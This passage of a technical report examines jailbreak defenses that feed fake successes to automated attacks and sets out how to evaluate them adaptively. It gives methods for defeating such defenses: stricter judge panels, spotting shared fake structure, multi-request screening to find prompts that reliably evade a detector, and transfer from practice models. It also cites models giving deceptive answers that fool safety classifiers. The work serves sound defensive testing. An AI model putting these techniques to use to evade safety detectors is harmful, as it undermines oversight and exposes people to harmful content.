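which is 39% after 10 attempts, 92% after 50 and 99% after 100. The attempts don't have to be independent for success to become nearly certain. If the chance of an acceptance never falls below some fixed $\epsilon > 0$ while the search continues, the chance of having found nothing after $N$ attempts is at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$, which shrinks toward zero.

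With misdirection, the judge accepts fakes as well as real jailbreaks. The share of accepted answers that are real is

$$\eta = \frac{\beta_D(1-\beta_A)}{\beta_D(1-\beta_A) + \gamma_A(1-\beta_D)} = \frac{0.0485}{0.0485 + 0.6745} \approx 0.067$$

More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the real share stays at 6.7%. An attacker who can verify $K$ of them therefore succeeds with probability at most

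$$1 - (1-\eta)^K$$

however large $N$ becomes. The bound is 6.7% for one check, 29% for five and about 97% for 50.

On average, the attacker has to check $1/\eta$ answers to find a real jailbreak. That is about 15 in this example, compared with one under blocking, so the defense protects by multiplying the number of checks. More convincing fakes could raise that number to at most 20, because an attacker who ignored the judge and read every answer would find a real jailbreak about once in $1/\beta_D = 20$ readings. A better detector could raise it further, since with a miss rate of 1% instead of 5%, the same fakes would force the attacker to make about 73 checks.

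### Stricter judges

An attacker can lower the number of checks by using a judge that is harder to fool. Soosahabi and Namsani tested six judges on 500 harmful answers and 500 fakes written by their defense, Contextual Misdirection via Progressive Engagement (CMPE). Llama Guard accepted 98% of the fakes, and HarmBench's classifier, the hardest to fool, accepted 43%. The rates for judges that give graded scores are approximate, because the researchers treated an average score of 0.6 as a 60% chance of acceptance. A judge that required a nearly perfect score might accept far fewer fakes.

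They also combined the six judges and required several of them to score an answer above a threshold. The first four columns below show their results. The last two are calculated from the model with a detector that misses 5%.

| Judges that must agree | Score required | Fakes accepted | Real jailbreaks missed | Checks per real jailbreak | Attempts per real jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 0.7 | 71% | 3% | 14.9 | 21 |
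| 3 of 6 | 0.8 | 44% | 4% | 9.7 | 21 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.9 | 31% | 8% | 7.4 | 22 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.7 | 42% | 10% | 9.9 | 22 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.8 | 16% | 12% | 4.5 | 23 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.9 | 8% | 18% | 2.9 | 24 |

As Soosahabi and Namsani emphasize, the stricter combinations also miss more real jailbreaks, but a missed jailbreak only means that the attacker has to make more attempts, which take little effort. Moving from the loosest rule to the strictest raises the number of attempts from 21 to 24 and cuts the number of checks from 15 to about 3.

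They also note that their harmful answers were direct and easy to recognize, so judges might miss more of the answers that real attacks produce. If the strictest combination missed half of those answers, the attacker would need 40 attempts but still only about 4 checks.

Other judges might do better than these six. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It wrongly accepted 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks in one set and 3.9% in the other. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as a jailbreak only if it passes three separate automated checks, for compliance, relevance and specific harmful content. Compared with 600 human labels, this method wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks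 and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

Neither test included answers written to fool a judge, so these error rates would probably be higher against misdirection. But a judge can be built to handle some of the tricks that fakes rely on. For instance, the judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) detects encoded answers and decodes them before scoring.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 5% of attempts succeed and a crude judge accepts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Only 14% of the accepted attempts are real successes. Adding a second judge that errs independently and accepts 85% of successes and 10% of failures raises this to 57%. A second judge that always repeated the first one's errors would add nothing. Requiring four high scores from Soosahabi and Namsani's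 six judges left only 8% of the fakes, so those judges evidently made somewhat different mistakes.

### Testing the assumptions

The worst-case assumption about prompts gives a valid upper bound but overstates the multiplier. In practice, many prompts get harmless answers, and judges wrongly count some of those as successes, so an attacker has to check results even without misdirection.

Suppose that only 10% of prompts would produce a harmful answer, the judge wrongly accepts 5% of ordinary failures and the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. With the other rates as before, misdirection raises the number of checks an attacker needs per real jailbreak from about 10 under plain blocking to about 27. The attacker does more checking than in the worst case, but misdirection multiplies it by less than 3 instead of 15.

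A human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that unnecessary checks are already common, even without planted fakes. Of 6,642 answers from undefended models that an automated judge had accepted as harmful, people rated only 1,437 (about 22%) as harmful. The paper appears to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. An attacker using that judge would have to read between four and five answers, on average, to find each real jailbreak. The audit also found requests on which several judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

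The model also relies on the detector and the attacker's judge making independent mistakes on answers of a given kind. This assumption fails if both use the same language model, because the judge will also miss the harmful answers that the detector misses. In Soosahabi and Namsani's simulation of blocking, with 100 attempts and one check, using Llama Guard as both detector and judge limited the attacker's success rate to 0.1%. With any of the other five judges, the rate was at least 94.7%, so an attacker can avoid the problem by choosing a different judge.

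Another simplification favors the defender. In the model, every accepted answer has the same chance of being real, so checking one doesn't help the attacker judge the next. In practice, fakes often share a pattern. All CMPE responses have the same three parts, so an attacker who has read a few could tell the judge to reject answers with that structure.

Testing a prompt on several requests can also reveal fakes without human checks. Timm and colleagues, who look for prompts that work on many requests, try each candidate on eight and test it further only if it succeeds on at least four. If the strictest combination of judges accepts 8% of fakes, independently for each request, a prompt that the detector always catches has about a 0.2% chance of passing this screen. With the loosest combination, the chance is about 95%. A strict judge would therefore let an attacker pick out a prompt that reliably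 evades the detector, which is far more useful than a single harmful answer.

The assumption that results are hard to verify holds for some requests but not others. An attacker can run malicious code to see whether it works, but checking instructions for making a dangerous substance may require an expert or a laboratory. Automated checks can also be wrong. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) describes a test in which a server sent five made-up responses to a tool that looks for leaked data. The tool confirmed three of them as vulnerabilities, though none disclosed any data. A target can fool a check that relies on the target's own text, just as it can fool a judge, so the attacker needs evidence from another source.

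### Prompts found elsewhere

Misdirection gives the defender no more protection than refusal against a prompt that an attacker found on another model and tries once. Soosahabi and Namsani treat this as the case $N = 1$. If the attacker checks the answer directly, the chance of success is $\beta_D$ whether the detector responds with a refusal or a fake. The attacker has only one answer to check and does not use it to guide a search that a fake could mislead.

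The same is true of a small collection of prompts. With a 5% miss rate and independent misses, an attacker who replays five prompts and reads all five answers succeeds about 23% of the time under either defense. Misdirection matters only when there are more accepted answers than the attacker can check.

How often such prompts work depends on the models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 4.7% of 3,212 prompts succeeded at least nine times in ten on all twelve models tested. Prompts transferred more often between models built from the same base model. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that hidden instructions that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. *SoK* (2026) reports that prompts from some attacks,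 including PAIR, succeeded more often on the model they were transferred to than on the one used to create them, probably because the original model was harder to break.

An attacker can also make the practice model more like the target. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, trained a practice model on the target's answers to harmless prompts and found that jailbreaks then transferred better. Misdirection should not interfere with this training, because harmless prompts rarely trigger misdirection. The trapdoor defense for image classifiers was harder to evade this way, because a practice model trained on the defended classifier's answers inherited the trapdoors.

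Adversarial examples transferred from other models often fooled image classifiers with obfuscated gradients, because those defenses hid the gradient that attackers use to find such examples without removing them. With misdirection, a transferred prompt may fail because it still has to get past the detector. A refusal would have stopped it equally well, so its failure is not evidence that the fake successes added protection.

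### CMPE against three attacks

CMPE builds each fake in three steps. A language model first writes a cooperative opening. The defense then removes the punctuation from the attacker's prompt, adds connecting words, shuffles everything and has the model expand the result to about 200 words. The expanded text keeps the vocabulary of the request but loses its meaning. Finally, the model adds a detailed follow-up question. Fakes without this question got noticeably lower scores from a judge.

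The model that writes the fakes has had its refusals suppressed, because ordinary models often refuse to process harmful prompts. Soosahabi and Namsani also tried simply telling this model to write a misleading answer, but it sometimes produced harmful content instead, so the shuffling is an important safety measure.

The CMPE experiments ran PAIR, GPTFuzz and AutoDAN-Turbo on 50 harmful requests. GPTFuzz repeatedly alters jailbreak templates, while AutoDAN-Turbo collects strategies and reuses those that score well. PAIR and GPTFuzz had up to 50 iterations per request, and AutoDAN-Turbo had up to 20 rounds. The targets were Vicuna-13B and a Llama 3 model with its refusals suppressed. Llama Guard screened every answer, and the defense replaced flagged answers with either a refusal or a CMPE fake.

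Each count in the table is out of 50 runs. An accepted answer is one the attack reported as a success, and a real answer is one that passed the researchers' own validation.

| Attack | Target | Blocking: accepted | Blocking: real | CMPE: accepted | CMPE: fakes among these | CMPE: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna | 8 | 5 | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| PAIR | Llama 3 | 12 | 5 | 47 | 47 | 0 |
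| GPTFuzz | Vicuna | 23 | 10 | 48 | 44 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz | Llama 3 | 22 | 10 | 48 | 42 | 1 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Llama 3 | 13 | 8 | 26 | 26 | 0 |

Under blocking, 84 of the 300 runs reported a success, of which 41 were real and 43 were ordinary false positives. With CMPE, 217 runs reported a success, but only one was real. Of the other 216, nine were ordinary false positives and 207 were fakes.

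Much of this drop occurs because the attacks stop early. GPTFuzz averaged 34 to 38 iterations per request under blocking but fewer than 7 with CMPE, and PAIR's average fell from more than 40 to between 16 and 20. If the rate of real jailbreaks per iteration had stayed the same, the shorter runs of these two attacks would have produced about 8 instead of the original 30, but they produced 1. The remaining gap might come from misleading feedback, or the attacks might need more iterations before they start to work.

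On Vicuna, AutoDAN-Turbo is a cleaner test of spoiled feedback, because 45 of its 50 runs ended without a reported success and it used nearly all its rounds. Real jailbreaks fell from 3 to 0, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

The results under blocking also suggest that success may approach 100% more slowly in practice than the model predicts. In the earlier judge test, Llama Guard missed 6.9% of harmful answers on average. At that rate, with PAIR's judge and a target that always complies, the model predicts a 97% chance of success after 50 attempts. But PAIR got a real jailbreak on only 10% of requests, even from the Llama 3 model that rarely refuses. Llama Guard's misses may be concentrated on certain requests, so that repeating the attack on the others helps little. PAIR's prompts may also have drawn many harmless answers.

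### An attack that expects fakes

Soosahabi and Namsani then adapted PAIR to the defense. They warned its judge that the target might return cooperative answers with no usable content and told it to score these 1 to 3 out of 10. Whenever the judge reported a success, the attack sent the prompt three times and counted the success only if at least two of the answers passed.

On Vicuna with CMPE, the adapted attack produced 2 real jailbreaks in 50 runs, compared with none for ordinary PAIR. The adapted attack produced 5 under blocking. Neither difference is statistically significant. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.49 for 0 versus 2 and about 0.44 for 2 versus 5, so the experiment can't show whether the adaptation helped or whether CMPE still protected the model better than blocking.

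Warning a judge is not enough to make it reliable, since fakes still ended 35 of the runs, down from 43. The attacker would have had to read 37 accepted answers to find the 2 real ones, or about 18 for each real one. Under blocking, the attacker would have had to read 8 answers to find 5 real ones.

The adapted attack was also fairly weak. It used a single judge model, although the strictest combination of six had rejected 92% of the fakes. It also still stopped at the first answer that passed. The 37 runs that stopped this way had used an average of about 17 of their 50 iterations, so an attacker who read the answer and recognized a fake could have resumed the search with about 33 left.

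### Does checking by hand cancel the benefit of automation?

Soosahabi and Namsani argue that an attacker who has to rely on human checks loses the main advantage of an automated attack. The attacker has to check answers in every cycle, because fake successes left until the end may already have stopped the search or steered it toward useless prompts. Five checks per cycle add up to 100 over 20 cycles. Early cycles are the most vulnerable to fakes, because an attack that has not yet found a weakness must accept weak signs of progress. They also point out that even advanced judge models can need human oversight on expert topics.

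Whether misdirection deters attackers depends on the detector and the cost of a check. Suppose an attempt costs one cent, a check costs one dollar, and the detector misses 5% of attacks. With the loosest combination of judges, a real jailbreak then costs about $1.20 under blocking and $15 under misdirection. The strictest combination lowers the cost under misdirection to about $3. Few serious attackers would give up over these amounts, and the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that a research team can have thousands of answers read.

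If the detector misses only 0.1%, the cost under the loosest combination is about $11 with blocking and $740 with misdirection, and under the strictest it is about $110 with misdirection. Misdirection therefore helps most when the detector is already very good, because the attacker needs many attempts and has to check the fakes that most of them produce. The same multiplier would make the search far more expensive for requests where each check takes an expert several hours. However, an attacker who found one prompt that reliably evades the detector would pay for the search once and could then use the prompt on many requests.

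## How to run an adaptive evaluation of a safeguard that misleads search

Soosahabi and Namsani's adapted version of PAIR was designed to account for fake answers, but it still stopped at the first answer that passed its check. A better test would have fixed this, and much of the method for designing one already exists for image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collected the mistakes that had made weak defenses look strong. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned several of these mistakes into measurements that a program can make. Both deal mostly with attacks that visibly fail. Decoys and fake successes can also make a failed attack look successful, so some of the checks need changes.

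### State the claim and the attacker

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defense needs a threat model because, without one, either no experiment or almost any experiment can contradict its claims. Safeguards that mislead search usually come with one of three claims, and different evidence would refute each.

| Claim | What the defender has to specify | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No attack exists | Which inputs the attacker may use | One working input |
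| Attacks cost more | The unit of cost and the system used for comparison | An attack that succeeds for less than the stated cost |
| Attacks are traceable | The fingerprint and its false-alarm rate | A working attack without the fingerprint, or frequent false alarms |

The fairest way to test whether fake responses make attacks take more effort is usually to compare them with plain refusals from the same model and detector. A comparison with an undefended model would also attribute the detector's effect to the fake responses.

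The threat model must also specify what the attacker knows. *PIPETTE* (2026), which concerns instructions hidden in the data that agents read, distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". An iterative-adaptive attack changes its input in response to the target's answers, while a defense-adaptive attacker knows how the defense works. Ordinary PAIR is iterative-adaptive but not defense-adaptive, because it runs the same loop against every defense. A test of a misleading safeguard needs an attack that is adaptive in both senses.

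Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against attackers who don't know about the defense. They allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. A random seed that selects which fake answer to send could qualify, but the fact that the service sends fakes could not, because an attacker can discover it by reading a few answers. A list of trap tokens trained into a model's weights might not qualify, because replacing it requires retraining the model.

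### Fix the number of trials

The claim determines how many trials the test needs, even if no attack succeeds. If an attack has a true success rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

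| Trials without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

A claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed needs about 300 trials without a success, and a claim of under 0.1% needs about 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this calculation to eight public sets of harmful requests. Seven are large enough to support the 1% claim, but none can support the 0.1% claim. If the true success rate were 0.1%, a test with the 520 requests in AdvBench would find no successful attacks 59.4% of the time.

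The limit holds only if the trials are independent and the tester chose their number beforehand, as *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) specifies for a similar bound. The attempts within an attack search are not independent, because each one depends on those before it. So *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats an adaptive attack with several passes as a single trial with its own budget. By this standard, a GCG run that evaluates 256,000 suffixes is one trial.

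Repeating the search does not fully make up for a small set of requests. Three searches on each of 100 requests give 300 results, but if one search fails on a request, the others probably will too. A tester can allow for this by treating each request as a cluster and resampling whole clusters to estimate the uncertainty. This method fails when every result is zero, because every resample is also zero and the interval shrinks to a point. *Cortex* warns that such an interval does not mean there is no uncertainty. A cautious tester would then count 100 trials and report an upper limit of 3%.

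If some attacks succeed, the tester needs an interval for the rate. The Wilson interval contains every true rate $p$ that is compatible with the observed rate $\hat p$, and its endpoints solve

$$(\hat p - p)^2 = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Three successes in 300 trials give an observed rate of 1% and an interval from about 0.3% to 2.9%, which does not support a claim of under 1%.

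Comparisons need large samples too. If 5 of 100 attacks succeed against refusals and none of 100 succeed against fakes, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06. These limits apply only to the tested attack, at the tested budget, on similar requests. A better attack could have a much higher success rate, and more trials of the weaker one would not reveal this.

### Tell testers about the fakes and give them a switch

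A developer's own red team, the staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses, often uses the same automated loops and judges as outside attackers, so misdirection can make its measured success rate too high or too low. If the team counts fake jailbreaks as real, the rate is too high and the team wastes time investigating harmless answers. If it removes the fakes only after the search has stopped, the rate is too low, because the search ended before it could find a real jailbreak.

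The second error can hide a decline in safety. Suppose a developer releases a new version of a model, and it is much easier to jailbreak than the old one. If most searches still stop at a fake after a few attempts, the measured success rate may barely change. The developer would learn about the problem only from an attacker who kept searching.

Outside testers are worse off because they may not know that the system sends fakes. They could report a harmless answer as a serious vulnerability, or notice that it is harmless and conclude that the attack failed for some other reason. Answers can mislead in this way even without such a safeguard. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Panfilov and colleagues (2025) in which models gave deceptive, harmful-sounding answers that fooled safety classifiers.

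Developers should tell testers that the system sends decoy responses and describe what triggers them. Testers also need a switch with at least three settings: the full defense, the same detector with plain refusals, and no safeguard. The switch should change nothing else, and ordinary users must not be able to reach it. A defense built into a model's weights has no such switch, so the developer has to supply comparison models that lack the decoys.

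It also helps if the tester keeps a private log that marks every fake. In the main test, the attack should not see the log, because a real attacker would not have it. The tester uses it afterwards to find out where searches went wrong. In a second test, the attack can read the log, which simulates an attacker who recognizes every fake. If the attack's success rate stays low, the protection does not depend on the fakes being convincing. If it rises sharply, better judges will probably weaken the defense.

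Disclosing a safeguard's details to testers need not spoil the deception, because testers can keep them confidential and the threat model should already assume that attackers know the general method. Without a working copy, outside tests also become slow and expensive. Carlini and colleagues mention that one team re-evaluating image defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing their security.

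### Search with a signal the defense leaves intact

The tester should next write down which signals the defense corrupts and choose at least one search that does not depend on them.

- If the defense corrupts the gradient, the tester can propose token swaps at random or with an evolutionary search and compare their actual losses. An attacker model trained on the target's answers also needs no gradient from the target.
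- If the defense changes the shape of the loss, the attack needs an objective that scores complete answers, and it should exclude known decoys from the search.
- If the defense fools the judge, the attack needs a different judge, adapted to the kinds of fakes that the defense produces. Where possible, it should check results directly instead of relying on the wording of an answer.
- If the defense triggers the stopping rule, the attack should use its full budget and keep every answer for later scoring.

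Tramèr and colleagues describe their work on image defenses as a repeated cycle. They built a loss that gradient descent could reduce, chose a way to minimize it, and used what they learned from each attempt to revise both. Testers of language-model safeguards should also expect to revise their attacks repeatedly, because the first adaptive attack may have errors.

Another check is to develop attacks on an undefended copy of the model and try them on the defended one. Carlini and colleagues recommend making the source model as similar as possible to the defended one, because such attacks avoid the signals that the defense has distorted. If they succeed on many requests where direct search fails, the defense has probably disrupted the search. If they fail, the result is harder to interpret, because transferred attacks often fail for reasons unrelated to misdirection. A failed attack can still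 serve as a starting point for a search on the defended model.

Using many attacks helps less if they all work in nearly the same way. The tester should include different kinds of search and count a request as broken if any of them succeeds. Carlini and colleagues recommend this because averaging over attacks, or reporting only the best one, can hide that different attacks break different inputs.

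Skilled people should also try to break the safeguard, as in Nasr and colleagues' contest. They should know that the system sends fakes and be free to continue after an apparent success. They can notice a pattern in the fakes that an automated judge misses, and the tester can then add it to the automated attack.

### Look for faults in the attack

A search may fail because of an ordinary fault unrelated to the safeguard's strength. Pintor and colleagues identified six such faults in gradient attacks. The last column of the table lists their checks for these faults, adapted to language models.

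| Fault | Check for image attacks | Similar check for language models |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Compare GCG's suggested swaps with random ones |
| The loss is unstable | The loss changes by an average of at least 10% after tiny random changes to the image | Send the same prompt several times and compare the scores |
| The attack discards a success | An earlier image fooled the model but the last one did not | Score every answer from the run |
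| The search is unfinished | The best loss is still falling at the end | Double the budget and look for new jailbreaks |
| The attack aimed at the wrong target | The image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Count answers that satisfy the attack's judge but fail an independent check |
| The search is stuck | The attack fails even without a limit on the change | Run an unlimited embedding attack if the weights are available |

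The third fault appeared in the four most popular libraries for such attacks, where the standard PGD program returned the last image it had tried, even when an earlier one had fooled the model. Misdirection can cause a similar error if a search finds a real jailbreak but its judge ranks a more convincing fake above it. Saving and scoring every answer prevents this.

The fifth check is the most useful for detecting misdirection. Pintor and colleagues designed it for attacks that ignore part of a defense, such as a detector. An attack on the trapdoor defense that considered only the classifier would fail this check, because its images fooled the classifier but not the detector. With a language model, the attacker's judge can serve as the stand-in. If an independent check rejects many of the answers that judge accepts, the search was optimizing for the wrong thing.

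For unfinished searches, Pintor and colleagues track the lowest loss found so far. If $b_t$ is that value after $t$ steps, they in effect compute

$$D = \frac{b_{n-10} - b_n}{b_0 - b_n}$$

for a search of $n$ steps. They consider a search unfinished if $D$ is at least 1%, meaning that the last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement. A search that has settled into a decoy would pass this check, so the tester also has to look at the answers.

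They ran the checks on seven defenses, most of which had flawed original evaluations. Fixing the faults lowered accuracy under attack from 32–95% to 0–9%. The checks found no faults in two sound evaluations, one of an undefended model and one of an adversarially trained model.

Pintor and colleagues test for missing gradients and unstable losses on ten images before running the full attack, because either fault would waste the whole run. Afterwards they check for the next three faults, and they try an unlimited attack if the search still fails for no apparent reason. They caution that an evaluation that passes every check can still overstate robustness, because the checks cover only known faults.

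### Show that the attack can succeed

A positive control is a test that should succeed if the method works. Here, the tester runs the same attack on the undefended model. If the attack rarely succeeds there, the tester can learn little about the defense from it. The small GCG tests of TrapSuffix had this problem.

The tester also needs a deliberately weakened version of the safeguard, because an attack that succeeds on an undefended model may have no way to deal with the safeguard. For randomized defenses, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices first. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault. Once it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate falls. The same researchers also recommend turning down any setting meant to make attacks harder, to confirm that the model becomes vulnerable.

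For a safeguard that sends fake answers, the tester can weaken the detector so that it misses 50% of harmful answers, then 20%, then 5%, and run the attack at each setting. An attack that can find gaps should succeed more often when the gaps are larger. If it fails even when the detector misses half of all harmful answers, its failure against the full defense is little evidence that the defense works.

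For a more demanding control, the developer can leave a gap on purpose, for example by making the detector ignore one style of prompt without telling the attacking team which one. If the team's search never finds the gap, it might also miss an accidental one of similar size. The tester can check the attacker's judge by replacing the fakes with obvious nonsense. A judge that accepts the nonsense is too weak to guide an adaptive attack.

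When a test needs a new kind of attack, Carlini and colleagues advise trying it on defenses already known to be broken, or on models built to be insecure. This can reveal that the attack itself doesn't work.

### Switch off the misleading part

The tester then has to find out how much of the protection comes from misleading the search. This requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. The invented results below show how many of 100 requests got a real harmful answer under each attack.

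| Version | Attack stops at first apparent success | Attack uses its full budget |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 80 | 85 |
| Detector with refusals | 40 | 41 |
| Detector with fakes | 4 | 38 |

In the first column, fakes cut successful attacks from 40 to 4, but most of this benefit disappears in the second column, where the attacker continues. The remaining difference, 41 against 38, could easily be chance. The detector still prevents about half of the attacks. The fakes may also make the attacker check more answers, so the tester should record the number of checks in every run.

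The tester should adapt the attack separately to each version. *RATION* (2026) tuned attacks against its own access-control system for AI agents, then replayed them unchanged against other systems. The paper acknowledges that this may understate how vulnerable the other systems are. *APEX* (2026), which presents another defense for agents, avoids this problem by tuning each attack with feedback from the defense it will be tested against.

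For decoys trained into a model, the comparison model should receive the same amount of training on the same questions, with ordinary refusals instead of decoys. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar comparison because changes that are not meant to provide security can still make an attack fail. If the comparison model resists the search equally well, the resistance should not be attributed to the decoys. If it resists much less, the tester should check whether the difference disappears when the search uses a different objective.

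### Plot success against budget

A single success rate doesn't show how the result depends on the attacker's effort, so the tester should plot the share of requests with a real jailbreak against the number of queries and, separately, against the number of answers the attacker has to check. For image attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. They point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

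Misdirection can create a false plateau. If most runs stop at a fake within 20 queries, the curve flattens after that because few searches are still running. A plateau is informative only if the runs continue. Even then, an attack can improve late, as Nasr and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel did, so the tester should continue well past the first flat stretch.

A model can also give a harmful answer if someone repeats the same request often enough. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 and collected 100 answers to each. One of their judges, a language model, flagged at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests, although it had flagged none in their main test of the same requests. Some of the flagged answers were incoherent or unrelated, and the judge had many more chances to make a mistake.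 Every attack therefore needs a comparison with plain repetition at the same number of queries.

When attempts are independent, a tester can estimate success at smaller budgets from one large set. If $c$ of $n$ attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 3 of 100 attempts succeed, a set of ten attempts would include at least one success about 27% of the time. This calculation does not apply to the successive steps of an adaptive search, because later prompts depend on earlier answers. For an adaptive search, the tester has to record when each run first succeeded.

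### Judge whether the answers are harmful

The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when every answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model scored the answers using instructions from StrongREJECT. The researchers reviewed 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

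*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced those instructions because many papers had exaggerated how well their jailbreaks worked. It also found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. Its scoring method, as Nguyen and colleagues present it, is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

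Scoring responses on how specific and convincing they are helps filter out accidental empty jailbreaks, but a good fake is designed to be both. A fake rated 4 out of 5 on both scales scores 0.75, above the 0.5 threshold that Nguyen and colleagues used. The judge for a misdirection test therefore has to assess whether the content is correct and usable, for example by comparing it with a reference answer. It should also differ from the judges that the defender used to develop the fakes and that the attacker used to guide the search.

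Even without fakes, judges make very different mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts with human labels for 596 answers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge accepts. A specialized classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general-purpose language models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The paper recommends reporting both figures, correcting the attack success rate for the judge's precision, and attacking the judge to see how easily it fails.

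The number of individual answers that are harmful equals the number the judge accepts as harmful, multiplied by its precision and divided by its recall. If a judge with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 accepts 100 answers, about 300 of all the answers it judged are harmful. Correcting only for precision would give 90.

The tester has to measure the judge's precision again with the safeguard in place, because precision measured on an undefended model does not carry over to a defended one. Suppose a judge accepts 97% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. If half of the answers are harmful, its precision is about 91%. If a safeguard reduces the harmful share to 1%, the precision falls to about 9%, even if the fakes are no more convincing than ordinary harmless answers.

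A judge's errors also accumulate when an attack produces many answers. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has about a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several accepted answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. A panel of judges cannot replace a human audit, because the judges can agree on a wrong verdict.

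People should check a random sample that includes answers the judge rejected. If they find no harmful answers among 100 rejected ones, up to 3% of all rejected answers could still be harmful, or about 300 missed jailbreaks in 10,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* audited only accepted answers because checking the rest would have taken too much work, so it could not measure how many harmful answers the first judge had missed.

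The reviewers should not know which defense produced an answer or how the judge scored it. For example, *SynChain* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, drew a random sample of 100 runs across systems and defenses, regardless of outcome, and showed reviewers only the task and the record of what the agent did. The reviewers agreed with the automated judge on 96 runs, and the other four were false positives.

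To test misdirection, reviewers also need instructions to assess separately whether an answer appears to comply and whether someone could use it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reviewers counted an answer as harmful if it showed an intention to comply, even if the content was wrong. That is a reasonable way to measure whether a model's refusals work, but a convincing fake could count as harmful. Answers on technical subjects will need expert reviewers.

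Some answers will remain unclear. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes an audit of 240 answers with an "ambiguous" category for partial compliance. After two reviewers settled their disagreements, only 132 were clearly safe or clearly harmful. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the proportion of unclear answers would be lower in an ordinary test. Testers can report the success rate twice, once with ambiguous answers counted as harmful and once without them.

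### Report harm, tracing and claimed success separately

The report should give three rates, each as a share of all requests:

- *Raw harm* counts requests for which the attack obtained a truly harmful answer at any point.
- *Traced harm* counts the part of raw harm in which the defender's fingerprint identified the prompts responsible.
- *Attacker-claimed success* counts requests for which the attack program reported a success.

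Suppose an attack on 200 requests records 150 successes. Only 20 of them are real, the attack obtained no other harmful answers, and the defender can trace 15 of the 20. Claimed success is then 75%, raw harm is 10% and traced harm is 7.5%. A paper could call either of the first two figures the attack success rate, or it could use the 2.5% that is both real and untraced, as TrapSuffix's metric does.

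The untraced rate is the right measure only if the service blocks traced prompts before anyone receives an answer. Otherwise, the attacker already has the harmful content, even though tracing may help the defender respond. The gap between claimed success and raw harm shows how badly the safeguard misled this attacker, but it doesn't measure how safe the system is.

The report also needs to state how the defense affects ordinary users. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most published evaluations leave out false alarms, and notes that stopping 95% of attacks is of little use if the defense also flags 40% of legitimate activity. For defenses that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend a curve that shows how false alarms and detection change with the threshold. The false-alarm test for a misdirection defense should include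 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because a false alarm there gives the user a misleading answer instead of a refusal.

### Use AI agents to design attacks

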